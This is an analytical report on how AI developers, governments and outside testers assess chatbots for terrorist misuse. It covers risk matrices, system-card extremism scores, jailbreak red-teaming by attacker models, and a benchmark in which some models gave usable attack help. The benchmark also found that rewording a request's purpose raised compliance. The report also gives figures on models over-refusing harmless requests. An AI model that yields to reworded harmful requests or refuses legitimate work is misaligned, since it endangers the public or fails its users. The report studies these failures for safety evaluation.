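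The finer division is useful for testing, because the benchmark found that models refused questions about some weapons far more often than about others, a difference that GIFCT's single entry for weapons and tactics would hide. But 152 kinds may be too many for ranking. The organisation's tracker held only a little over 30 incidents in mid-2026, so many of the 152 probably have no known case, and any likelihood score for those would be mostly guesswork.

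Official lists use even broader categories. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names CBRN and explosive weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation as systemic risks. Heath points out that it does not name terrorism separately. The UK's AI Security Institute lists criminal misuse, also without naming terrorism. A bill in the US Congress would require annual assessments of terrorist use of generative AI for six years, but would not require developers to test for it. A company using lists like these could test thoroughly for biological weapons without checking how its model handles requests for help with a vehicle attack.

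### GIFCT's threat matrix

The working group's report places the nine threats on a matrix by likelihood and impact. GIFCT says it consolidated the scores from the contributions of the group's members, who drew on their expertise, evidence from completed and foiled attacks, and their discussions of each threat. Each score is relative to the other threats, so the matrix does not give the probability of any of them.

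GIFCT reports that its three working groups for 2025 had a combined 178 members from 40 countries, with 39% from civil society, 38% from technology companies and 23% from governments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft took part in that year's programme. Companies' judgement is valuable because they have seen misuse that nobody else can see. They also have an interest in how threats are scored, since a high score may create pressure to spend money on a threat.

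In the accompanying text, the group describes two activities as "priority": looking up attack-relevant information and getting help with attack planning. A developer that followed the group's judgments would probably test these first among the common threats. It would treat CBRN planning, which the group judges less likely but more damaging, as a special case. It would also spend less on detecting audience analysis, because the group considers recruitment less common.

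Some of the evidence behind the judgements is weak. The group's four example attacks include one in New Orleans, where the attacker used smart glasses, and one in Las Vegas, which was an apparent suicide. If both counted fully towards the score for attack planning, they made AI-assisted planning look more common among terrorists than it was. The threat may still deserve its priority, because better evidence appeared later.

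GIFCT's note also doesn't specify what "likelihood" covers. It could mean the chance that someone asks a model for help, that the model gives useful help, or that an attack follows. For CBRN weapons, these chances could be very different, because many people might ask but hardly any could overcome the practical obstacles. "Impact" is similarly unclear, because there is no obvious way to compare the death toll of a bombing with the harm from a thousand translated posters.

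### Updating likelihood as evidence arrives

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes a way to estimate how likely a misuse is and to revise the estimate later. Goldstein was at Georgetown University and Sastry at OpenAI when they wrote it. PPOu stands for plausibility, performance and observed use, three stages that each address a different question about an AI system, X, and a malicious use, Y.

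Plausibility means whether an AI system can do a given harmful task at all, even once. Specialists usually test this by red-teaming, which means trying to make the system do the task. A single success is enough to show plausibility, but testers who fail may have missed an ability that better wording or an added tool could bring out. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They suggest leaving a safety margin by treating a near miss as plausible if modest improvements could turn it into a success.

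Performance means how well an AI system does a task, and whether it does so more reliably, cheaply or easily than the alternatives. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The result drew policymakers' attention, but the exercise did not compare the chatbots with a search engine. Later studies that made such comparisons gave a less clear picture of the threat.

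Observed use means whether people actually use a model for a particular harmful purpose. Goldstein and Sastry look at the application, the actor and the frequency, using terrorism to illustrate all three. Suppose researchers expect terrorists to ask a model for help with a chemical weapon. After release, they might find that terrorists instead use it to plan the timing and location of an ordinary attack, which calls for different safeguards. Or they might find that the people asking about chemical weapons work for a poorly equipped state, in which case diplomatic pressure might help. One terrorist who asks once also poses a different risk from dozens of groups that ask routinely and follow up with practical questions.

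Goldstein and Sastry give an example of why observation matters. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that the Soviet Union would break into American networks if the source code for encryption became public. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide what they were doing.

The framework shows what kind of evidence supports each score in GIFCT's matrix. The interviews with former Boko Haram members, which appeared seven months after the matrix, add observed use of AI by an organised group for conventional weapons and tactics. That is a reason to raise the likelihood score for ordinary attack planning. The interviews give much less reason to raise the score for CBRN planning, which still depends mainly on plausibility and performance tests.

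Observed use is also biased evidence, because terrorists try to stay hidden and those whom investigators catch may differ from those they miss. Collecting more public cases can make the bias worse if the hidden cases are of another kind. Past behaviour may be a poor guide to how a new model will be used, since a group that found an earlier chatbot useless may try again. The framework also doesn't help with abuses that nobody has thought to list.

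The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism has published a risk assessment template in the workbook of a practice guide on AI and preventing violent extremism, launched in February 2026. The United Nations' announcement, *PVE Day* (2026), describes guidance mainly for officials, community organisations and others who work in prevention. The guide covers how extremists misuse AI, but its main purpose is to help these bodies use AI responsibly, with attention to human rights. Its intended user is closer to a charity considering a chatbot for people at risk of radicalisation than to a developer deciding whether to release a model. Heath notes that the guide is voluntary and places no duty on developers.

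### Can a matrix rank risks correctly?

Matrices are common in engineering, health care and government, and they have a well-known critic. In a 2008 paper, the risk analyst Tony Cox argued that they can put risks in the wrong order. His argument starts from the usual definition:

risk = frequency × severity

*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's main example, a two-by-two matrix in which frequency and severity are each either low or high. A risk is rated low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. Cox then supposed that more severe events are always rarer, so that frequency equals a constant minus severity.

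If frequency equals 0.75 minus severity, and both scales are divided into low and high at 0.5, an event with a severity of 0.6 has a frequency of 0.15 and a risk (severity times frequency) of 0.09. The matrix ranks it as medium because its severity is high. An event with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35 and a greater risk, 0.14, but the matrix ranks it as low because both values are below 0.5. With these numbers, the matrix gets the order wrong for every pair in which it ranks one event as medium and the other as low, whereas choosing at random would be right half the time.

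Terrorist misuse may come close to this pattern. Saltman and Gilmour contrast common uses that carry less risk of physical harm, such as making better propaganda, with rarer uses that carry more, such as creating weapons. Wolters Kluwer, which sells an alternative to risk matrices, quotes Cox's warning that this pattern can make them "worse than useless".

Cox also worked out the requirements for a consistent matrix, and Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his proof. At minimum, he requires every risk in the top category, red, to be greater than every risk in the bottom category, green. He also requires that a small increase in likelihood and impact not move a risk straight from green to red, and that equal risks get the same colour as far as the grid allows.

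Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix with three colours meets all these conditions. The cell for the highest likelihood and highest impact is red, every cell in the lowest-likelihood row or the lowest-impact column is green, and the other three cells are yellow.

If a company puts CBRN weapons in the lowest band for likelihood, a consistent three-by-three matrix must colour them green, however many people they could kill. That band includes likelihoods close to zero, and even a very large harm multiplied by a likelihood that low can be a small risk. The company can avoid this problem by setting a minimum likelihood for the band or by estimating the risk separately. But if it colours the cell red just because the outcome is frightening, it is no longer treating risk as likelihood multiplied by harm, which is the definition the grid depends on.

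Vatanpour and colleagues tested the criticism on real data. They used Canadian health records from 1987 to 1996 to find the frequencies of 12 infections that a blood transfusion can transmit. They gave each infection a severity from 10 to 100,000, using criteria adapted from the UK's National Health Service. The more severe infections did tend to be rarer, with a correlation of −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings.

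The matrix still separated low from medium risks correctly in the recorded cases, but the low category was so broad that some risks in it were a thousand times greater than others. Vatanpour and colleagues found a wrong ranking only after generating extra cases from a curve they had fitted to the data. The matrix rated two of these cases medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, but rated a mild, common infection low even though its risk on the same curve was 10. They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical effect in this example, and that a matrix should "inform, but not drive" decisions.

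Defenders of matrices reply that the tools are meant to set priorities, not to measure risk. Talbot (2018), a practitioner, values them for getting timely results from a workshop and for presenting complicated data, but he accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. He also criticizes Cox's paper for defining likelihood and consequence poorly, which suggests that better scales would help. For example, the National Health Service criteria define a severe injury as one that leads to long-term disability or adds more than 15 days to a hospital stay.

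The reply is only partly convincing, because setting priorities means ranking risks, and Cox showed that a matrix can rank them wrongly. Clear definitions make different people's ratings easier to compare, but they do not remove the problem of dividing a continuous scale into a few boxes. A matrix is most reliable for telling very large risks from very small ones and for exposing disagreement between the people who fill it in. A close call between neighbouring boxes needs a separate estimate.

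### Rare catastrophes and common attacks

The choice between rare and common threats would be hard even with perfect arithmetic. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot's help with ordinary attacks leads to ten deaths a year. Suppose it also creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths from that attack is also ten a year:

0.001 × 10,000 = 10

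A company could investigate the ordinary attacks, change a safeguard and see whether results improved. It could not check its estimate for the rare attack this way. If the true annual chance were 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, the expected toll would be only one death a year, but the company would be unlikely to discover the mistake from experience. The chance of a decade without such an attack would be about 99% under the higher estimate and 99.9% under the lower one.

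A good reason to prepare for rare attacks is that the first successful biological attack could kill thousands before a company could learn from it and correct its safeguards, as it can after small attacks. The case for concentrating on common attacks is that they already kill people, and that a safeguard against a demonstrated method is less likely to be wasted.

Defending against both kinds of threat takes the same specialists and the same testing time before a release. It also means refusing some requests, which users tolerate only up to a point. A company that refuses most chemistry questions to prevent a rare catastrophe may be able to refuse fewer questions on other subjects before customers complain. Some defences, such as recognising a banned user who opens a new account, help against both kinds of threat.

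Heath thinks developers give catastrophic risks too much weight relative to terrorism, and Tech Against Terrorism makes the same criticism of governments' pre-release reviews. Both have a professional interest in tests for terrorist misuse, but developers do handle the two kinds of risk separately, using safety frameworks for CBRN weapons and usage policies for most other terrorist misuse. They may therefore never rank the two together, in which case the priority each receives depends on the budget for its process.

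Much of any ranking depends on expert judgement, including parts that look like measurement. In the blood transfusion study, Vatanpour and colleagues gave HIV a severity of 100,000. Its frequency was one in a million, so its risk was 0.1. They rated the TT virus very low in severity, but its risk was 3 because it was so common. If they had given HIV a severity of ten million, its risk would have been 10 and it would have ranked above the TT virus. They took the frequencies from records but chose the severities themselves. For terrorist misuse of AI, experts usually have to supply both numbers.

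Experts' record at forecasting is a reason for caution. Goldstein and Sastry cite a review of 16 papers containing 400 long-term forecasts, which found that most of the papers were right less than half the time. Experts also badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at a standard mathematics test. Goldstein and Sastry mention the Delphi method as one way to collect expert judgements. Experts give their opinions separately, then revise them after considering one another's reasons. Goldstein and Sastry also cite research showing that training improves forecasts, but they expect high uncertainty to remain even when forecasters follow best practices.

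## What is tested and decided before a model is released?

Developers routinely test a new model for extremism, along with hate, violence and self-harm. They run separate tests for a few dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A poor result on a routine test can lead to more training or a new filter, while a high score on a capability test can oblige the company to add safeguards before launch or offer the model only to selected customers. The routine tests cover terrorist propaganda and plans for conventional attacks, so these have less influence on the decision to release the model.

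### Testers and graders

Saltman and Gilmour describe red-teaming at AI companies as the work of human specialists. Companies now combine these specialists with outside firms and with AI models that attack other models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) describes all three being used to test one model.

OpenAI's own red-teamers could read Astra's chain of thought (the working that a model writes out before it answers) and the internal rules behind its safeguards. This made it easier for them than for an outsider to find jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get past a model's safeguards. Attacker models such as OpenAI's GPT-Red also searched for jailbreaks automatically, and one part of that search took about 200,000 hours of AI-chip time. Four private firms attacked the model too, through a special connection that showed which safeguard had stopped each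 request. None of the firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

Most of this effort went into biological and cyber misuse. The attacker models also generated prompts about violence, but a tester who knows how to attack software may not know how a neo-Nazi teenager talks. Jonathan Hall, who reviews the UK's terrorism laws for the government, has said that developers need "some horrible little 15-year-old neo-Nazi in the room with them", OODA Loop reports. He is particularly worried that chatbots could persuade vulnerable people to carry out attacks, a risk that a tester looking only for dangerous instructions would miss.

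Large tests produce more replies than people can read, so programs grade many of them. In 2025 OpenAI used the same "policy graders" for replies to both plain harmful requests and known jailbreaks. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, uses a jury of AI models to decide whether a vague reply counts as a refusal. Human specialists have a narrower role. For Astra, experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples that OpenAI used to test its filters.

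Replies about extremism are harder to grade than replies about chemistry in one respect, because a slogan or historical comparison may be propaganda to one movement and mean nothing to everyone else. Working instructions for a weapon are dangerous whoever reads them. A grader who misses an extremist reference will mark the reply as safe, which raises the model's safety score.

Findings from pre-release tests can lead a developer to change a model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment that ran from 26 October until four days before the model's launch on 17 November. SecureBio tested several versions, including one without its usual filters. That version rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request on the test.

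The versions with full production safeguards refused all of those requests. If SecureBio had tested only those versions, it would not have learned that a single layer was blocking every request. A tester looking for the same weakness in how a model handles extremism would also need a version without filters, which only the developer can provide.

### Refusals, filters and whole conversations

In refusal training, a developer gives the model many examples of harmful requests and rewards it for responding safely. OpenAI's main measure is the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's reply and any actions stay within OpenAI's policies. A model can therefore pass by answering only the harmless part of a question instead of refusing outright. OpenAI also trained Astra to become stricter with users whom its systems have flagged as potentially high-risk, so the same question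 can get a fuller answer on one account than on another.

Newer models work as agents that can browse, run programs and use other services for the user. An agent could refuse a request in its final reply after it has collected the information. OpenAI therefore grades the agent's actions as well as its final reply, and reports that Astra handles requests for help with planning a violent attack more safely than its predecessor did.

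Filters work outside the model. Saltman and Gilmour note that a prompt filter can reword violent language to make a request less risky. Other filters check the reply. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations on sensitive subjects and a slower model to decide which replies to block. Another classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the reply while another program checks it.

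OpenAI applies this monitoring to biological and chemical misuse and to cyber misuse, the same division its capability tests use. A request for a recruitment speech falls in neither area, so the model's training or another OpenAI classifier has to catch it.

OpenAI also tests Astra on conversations about violence in which the user's intention becomes clear only from the context. It runs these tests on the model alone and again with safety context, a feature that combines warning signs from several conversations. The tests are closer than single questions to how a lone attacker might use a chatbot over several weeks. OpenAI reports significant gains for Astra on all of them.

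The same model can also behave differently from one product to another. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5, one of its 2026 models, handled harmful requests better on Claude's own website than through the connection other businesses use. On the website, Anthropic adds standing safety instructions to each conversation. The connection was tested without such instructions, so a business that writes good ones could narrow the gap. Anthropic also noticed that in long conversations Opus 5 sometimes gave more detail than was desirable, which a count of refusals would not reveal.

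Tests show that stricter safeguards can also block legitimate requests. In September 2026 SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But Astra also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. OpenAI likewise notes that GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model, may get some of its high safety scores by refusing too much. A model that refused to discuss terrorism at all would get a perfect score for extremism but be useless to a historian, so scores on harmful requests should be read alongside scores on harmless ones.

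### What system cards report on extremism

The three largest Western developers report on extremism in different ways. OpenAI gives it a score, shown in the table, where 1 would mean that every reply was safe. Heath compared the companies' documents in August 2026 and found that Anthropic had used extremism as a red-teaming scenario for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. He found no similar language in Google's model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

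| Model | Source and date | Extremism in the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI, 2025 | Scored category | 0.989 (0.920 for the older o3) |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | OpenAI, August 2026 | Scored category | 0.943 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, August 2026 | Scored category | 0.906 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI, August 2026 | Scored category | 0.925 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, 3 September 2026 | Scored category | On par with or better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
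| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, 22 September 2026 | Scored category | Lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not significantly |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Heath, on Anthropic's card of June 2026 | Red-teaming scenario | Heath mentions no score |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Heath, August 2026 | No similar language | None |

Readers can compare models by their scores if the test stays the same, but a statement that red-teaming included an extremism scenario shows only that the developer tested for it. For Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon, published figures from outside testers cover dangers other than extremism. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed single-attempt failure rates of 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse.

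OpenAI's scores of 0.989 in 2025 and 0.906 in August 2026 come from different tests, so the fall does not mean that its models became worse. OpenAI replaced its standard tests because its models had come close to full marks, which left little room to measure progress. It built the new ones from difficult user conversations that its existing models had not yet handled well, and it runs them without the filters that protect the product. A score of 0.906 therefore does not mean that the model mishandles 9% of all questions about extremism.

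OpenAI has used a representative sample of conversations to estimate failures in ordinary use. In March 2026 it estimated that, even without filters, 99.9534% of replies from GPT-5.4 Thinking would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. An average like this is useful for harassment, which many users might encounter, but less so for terrorism, because the few people who matter most also try hardest to get a harmful answer.

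The extremism test also seems to be small. In August OpenAI gave scores for six models, and all six were 0.906, 0.925 or 0.943, which are the scores that 48, 49 and 50 safe replies out of 53 would produce. The test could be larger, but 53 is the smallest number of conversations that could produce all three scores. If the test does contain 53 conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol and the model it replaced differ by two replies. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between them. With 53 conversations, a score of 0.906 is compatible with a true rate of safe replies anywhere from about 80% to 96%, so a model could become noticeably worse on extremism without the test detecting it.

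It is also unclear what the extremism category covers, because the cards Heath examined do not define extremism. OpenAI scores "violent illicit behavior" and hate separately, and in August GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.959 and 0.982 on them respectively. A terrorist's question about explosives might count as violent illicit behaviour, and an antisemitic poster as hate. The extremism score could then mostly cover what is left, such as praise for a banned group. Judging how well a model resists terrorist misuse would require all three scores and a description of how OpenAI sorts conversations into these categories.

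OpenAI's jailbreak tests provide a second view. Attacker models wrote prompts about violence that were meant to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI recorded how often each model refused. It published these results on 22 September 2026:

| Prompts about violence | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
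| Severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |

The margins of error suggest that each group had roughly 400 prompts, far more than the extremism test seems to have. Even so, the table probably overstates the improvement. The older models did badly partly because the attackers had prepared these prompts to defeat them, and an attacker who prepared prompts against Astra would presumably succeed more often than these did. To guard against flattering results, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in training, so Astra could not have learned that attacker's habits.

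A persistent user also gets more than one attempt. OpenAI therefore runs a further test in which attackers adapt to the model's replies, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt. If attempts succeeded or failed independently, the rule would be:

P(model resists all n attempts) = P(model resists one attempt)^n

If attempts were independent, a model that resists 98.3% of them would resist 20 in a row only about 71% of the time (0.983^20). Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than this, while one who keeps repeating a request that the model recognises may do worse. Repeated attempts also leave a record that can expose the account, so the score for a single reply measures only part of the defence.

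### Results that can hold up a release

OpenAI's safety framework is called the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The category a risk falls into has practical consequences.

OpenAI uses four biology tests, each with a threshold, to assess whether a model has "High" capability. In September 2026, GPT-6 Sol scored 50.6% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, well above the threshold of 31%. It passed the thresholds on two of the four tests and fell just short on a third. OpenAI treated the model as High and applied the corresponding safeguards. Staff wrote a report on those safeguards, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

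Astra needed stricter safeguards because it reached the higher "Critical" level for cyber capability. At that level, the framework requires safeguards even when only OpenAI's staff use the model. The company encrypted copies of the model, limited early internal use and paused internal work that did not yet comply. The public version will not build working demonstrations of software attacks, according to Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, and OpenAI planned to offer vetted users fuller access later.

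Anthropic made a similar decision in June 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, *Behold Mythos!* reports. Anthropic warned that these precautions were imperfect and could interfere with legitimate work.

Extremism scores come with no comparable threshold. OpenAI's August table gives them without a pass mark, whereas its biology tables show a threshold beside each score. OpenAI says it runs its routine tests without filters "to ensure the model's underlying behavior meets our safety bar", so a disastrous result would presumably delay a launch. It released GPT-6 Sol even though the model's extremism score had slipped. The drop was small enough to make that decision defensible, but an outsider cannot tell how far the score would have had to fall before the company acted.

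None of the three frameworks has a separate category for terrorism, as Heath found, and later documents from OpenAI fit his description. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, assesses the new models in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both models were rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only the larger one was rated High for self-improvement. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also contains the kinds of judgement the frameworks were written for. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a model's own misbehaviour would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", and described the models' cyber abilities as its strongest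 yet.

### What governments test and require

Some government bodies test models before release, but mainly for dangers other than terrorist misuse. Microsoft has agreed to let the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its advanced models. Heath reports that this testing covers related subjects such as criminal misuse, but that the agreements do not appear to include extremism as a separate threat. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes the UK institute's tests of whether the model follows its instructions and limits, and whether people can monitor its reasoning.

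Heath writes that the European Union's AI Office is the only institution in his comparison with real enforcement powers. It can compel a developer to grant access to a model, and developers can face large fines. The EU's code of practice does not list terrorism as a systemic risk, though some of the risks it does list could cover it. A chatbot that draws someone into an extremist movement might count as harmful manipulation, and a bomb plot falls under explosives, but help with planning a stabbing would probably fit none of the listed risks.

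Heath notes that the risk management framework of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology does not mention terrorism. The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, still a proposal when he wrote in August 2026, would require the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to report to Congress every year after consulting the Department of Homeland Security. It would place no duty on developers.

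Annual reports would also lag behind model releases. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) described new versions of both on 7 October, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November. An assessment of the models available in September would have been out of date before the end of the year. It could still help a developer choose what to test, since terrorists' aims change more slowly than models do.

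Governments can also restrict a model's distribution. The US and EU countries can impose export controls on technology that could help terrorists. Heath found no publicly documented case of a government using such controls on an AI model for that reason, although export controls did temporarily apply to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

National security agencies could give developers knowledge they lack about what terrorists are trying to do. A US presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 called for faster adoption of advanced AI in national security and for defences against threats that use AI. War on the Rocks argues that organisations are now needed to carry out such general principles, and cites two Washington research centres that want the government to share more intelligence with AI developers. Sharing it before a launch is difficult because agencies may not want to reveal what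 they know about a group, and a company cannot write a realistic test from a warning with the details removed.

### Should terrorism have its own category?

Heath argues that it should. He regards terrorism as clearly distinct from the malicious use of CBRN weapons, and the known cases of AI-assisted terrorism support him, since they mostly involve propaganda, target research and conventional weapons. A framework's biological and cyber tests may not cover any of these uses. A company could therefore meet every commitment in its framework and still release a model that gives a would-be attacker useful advice on tactics.

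A separate category for extremism would also bring resources. OpenAI's biological and cyber safeguards have their own monitors, specialist examples and a team of outside attackers, and someone senior has to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI tests for extremism in its routine tests, alongside sexual content and gore. If extremism became a framework category, OpenAI would have to say what level of failure was unacceptable and who would decide.

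The argument for leaving the frameworks unchanged is that they exist to prevent catastrophes, which the Center for AI Safety, quoted by Heath, describes as having "devastating consequences for vast numbers of people". A terrorist who used AI to cause harm on that scale would probably need a biological or chemical weapon or a major cyberattack, and the frameworks already cover those whoever the attacker is. Adding a category for smaller attacks could draw specialists away from the cases that could kill thousands.

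Terrorism is also technically hard to fit into the frameworks, because they define dangerous capabilities by what a model can do that earlier tools could not. That works for virology, where a model may go from useless to useful, but it works badly for knife attacks, which take almost no expertise, and for propaganda posters, which models have been able to write for years. Every current model would already have passed any threshold for that kind of capability. A terrorism category would need a different measure, such as how often the safeguards fail or how much a model helps over months of planning. There is no agreed way to measure the latter.

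Extremism also lacks an agreed definition. Governments disagree about which movements are terrorist, whereas experts can usually agree on whether a protocol helps someone grow a virus. A company that made release depend on extremism tests would have to choose between governments' lists or write its own. A broad definition could lead it to block political speech to meet a target, while a narrow one would leave out people who belong to no known group, including many of those who radicalise alone.

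Heath acknowledges that some scholars consider the threat overstated, but he cites more recent research to argue that AI already strengthens terrorist groups. He has a professional stake in the answer, as a consultant red-teamer for OpenAI and Anthropic and through his start-up. The companies also have a stake, because a new category would add costs and could give them another reason to delay a product.

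The objections apply more strongly to adding a new framework category than to improving routine tests. Without deciding whether terrorism counts as a catastrophic risk, OpenAI could define extremism, enlarge its test, report violent planning and propaganda separately, and publish a minimum score. Anthropic and Google could publish similar scores. Outsiders could then see whether a new model was worse than the last one and hold the company to its own minimum, though extremism would still not have the same standing as biological weapons.

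Heath goes further, proposing regular red-teaming exercises on terrorism that bring together developers, governments and people who work to prevent extremism. Some results would be published and the most sensitive kept private. He suggests that GIFCT, Tech Against Terrorism or the UK institute could organise the exercises. He also proposes a shared system, perhaps inside GIFCT, for collecting and checking intelligence on terrorist use of AI and passing it to companies. It would cover patterns of jailbreaking and other signs of misuse, which GIFCT's database of file fingerprints does not capture. He also wants the government institutes to have permanent teams that focus on terrorism, with funding that does not depend on a clause in a yearly bill.

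A developer builds its tests from conversations its own systems have noticed and attacks its testers can imagine. If a group has found a way to misuse a model while appearing to do ordinary work, the tests will not cover it and the model will pass. Shared intelligence would help most with this weakness, which a new category could not fix by itself.

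## How well do safeguards hold when outsiders test them?

Outside testers have obtained usable help with attacks from several of the best-known chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, although some models refuse far more reliably than others. Outsiders can ask questions that a developer has not thought of, and they have no stake in a product launch. But some want developers to adopt their benchmarks, and others campaign for stricter rules, so they have interests of their own. Their tests also measure only what a model writes, so they cannot show how many people could use the answers to carry out an attack.

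### The July 2026 pilot

Tech Against Terrorism published the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark on 1 July 2026. The organisation tested 27 models from the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Twenty-three were open-weight and four were closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer's own service. The tests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse in the organisation's taxonomy. Each was a single question in English, with no jailbreak, follow-up or second attempt after a refusal.

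Accounts of the test's size differ. The organisation reported using almost 2,500 prompts, while DW reported more than 2,300 requests. Adam Hadley, who directs the benchmark, writes that his team graded nearly 2,500 responses from the 27 models together, so the figure counts total responses, roughly 90 from each model.

| What the team measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Full refusals | 57% of responses |
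| A warning followed by the full answer | 15% of responses |
| Usable help beyond a web search | About a third of responses |
| Refusals of questions about explosives | Around 80% |
| Refusals of questions about knives, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms | About a third |
| Compliance with requests about operational security, agentic planning and autonomous operations | About two-thirds |

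Operational security means keeping a plot hidden, and agentic planning means having an AI agent work through the steps of a plan. Hadley attributes the uneven results to developers building safeguards around the questions they expected. Another likely reason is that planning questions look more ordinary than questions about bombs. A journalist protecting a source may ask how to keep communications private, so a model that always refused such questions would fail many legitimate users. Changing the stated purpose of a request also raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

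### Refusals, warnings and useless answers

A refusal rate is a poor measure of danger unless someone also checks what the other replies contain. In the pilot, 43% of responses were not full refusals, but according to DW, only 32% of all responses contained usable information. If none of the full refusals did, about 11% of all responses tried to help, at least in part, but gave the user nothing usable.

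Some replies began with a warning and then answered the request. A grader who looked only at how a reply began would have counted these as refusals and reported a refusal rate of 72% instead of 57%. In these cases the model had enough information to label the request harmful but still supplied the content, so better detection alone would not have helped.

Hadley wants developers to measure a model's willingness to help separately from the usefulness of its answers, because the two failures need different remedies. A knowledgeable model that reliably refuses is safe as long as its refusals hold. If a model complies but answers badly, a more knowledgeable successor may be dangerous. Wrong answers can also hurt people, as the deaths in ISWAP's motorcycle training showed, but they don't count as uplift.

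### Comparing answers with a web search

To measure uplift, Hadley's team had an AI agent run web searches equivalent to each prompt and collect what a competent person could find in public sources in a similar time. The team graded how much the model's answer added to those findings. On CBRN subjects, the team also considered accuracy, since an answer full of confident errors gives no real help.

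Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond what the public can find online. Nine of them gave accurate content that someone could act on. Hadley's example of that content is about explosives, so the result does not show that nine models could help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon.

A count of models that failed at least once also depends on how many chances each had to fail. As an invented example, suppose every model answered 20 such questions and gave a dangerous answer to 4% of them, independently each time:

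P(at least one dangerous answer) = 1 − 0.96^20 ≈ 0.56

About 15 of 27 models would then fail at least once, even though each handled 96% of the questions safely. The count is still useful because one good answer may be all an attacker needs for a weapon that could kill thousands, but it doesn't show how often a model typically fails.

The comparison also depends on how well the agent searches. If it searches poorly, every chatbot looks more helpful, but if it searches better than most people, the comparison may understate how much a chatbot would help a beginner. Yuri Neves of Moonshot questioned in DW whether information from a chatbot makes a qualitative difference if people can get it elsewhere. Hadley concedes that a determined person will eventually find most of it, but argues that the models make finding it quicker and easier.

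An experiment could test his argument by having one group of people plan a task with a chatbot and another with only a search engine. Specialists would then compare the plans without knowing which group wrote each one. This is legally difficult for weapons. ASIS International quotes a warning in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that researchers who study AI assistance with weapons development, or publish the results, may inadvertently violate national security laws or weapons treaties. Relevant data is also often classified.

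### How far the pilot's results reach

The sample tilts towards open-weight models, while many chatbot users rely on a few closed ones, so an average over the 27 models does not describe what a typical user would get. Two of the 27 were versions whose safeguards third parties had deliberately removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If the overall figures include these two, and all their compliant answers were usable, about 27% of answers from the other 25 models were usable, compared with 32% overall.

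Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. The two stripped models and two from Mistral ranked lowest. With about 90 responses per model, a failure rate of 30% has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points, so small gaps in the ranking could be due to chance. Hadley concludes that openness did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones, but four closed models are too few to settle that.

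Graders have to use judgement to decide whether an answer is "usable", and the organisation's announcement gives no figure for how often they agreed. The pilot also could not detect excessive caution, because every question in it was harmful.

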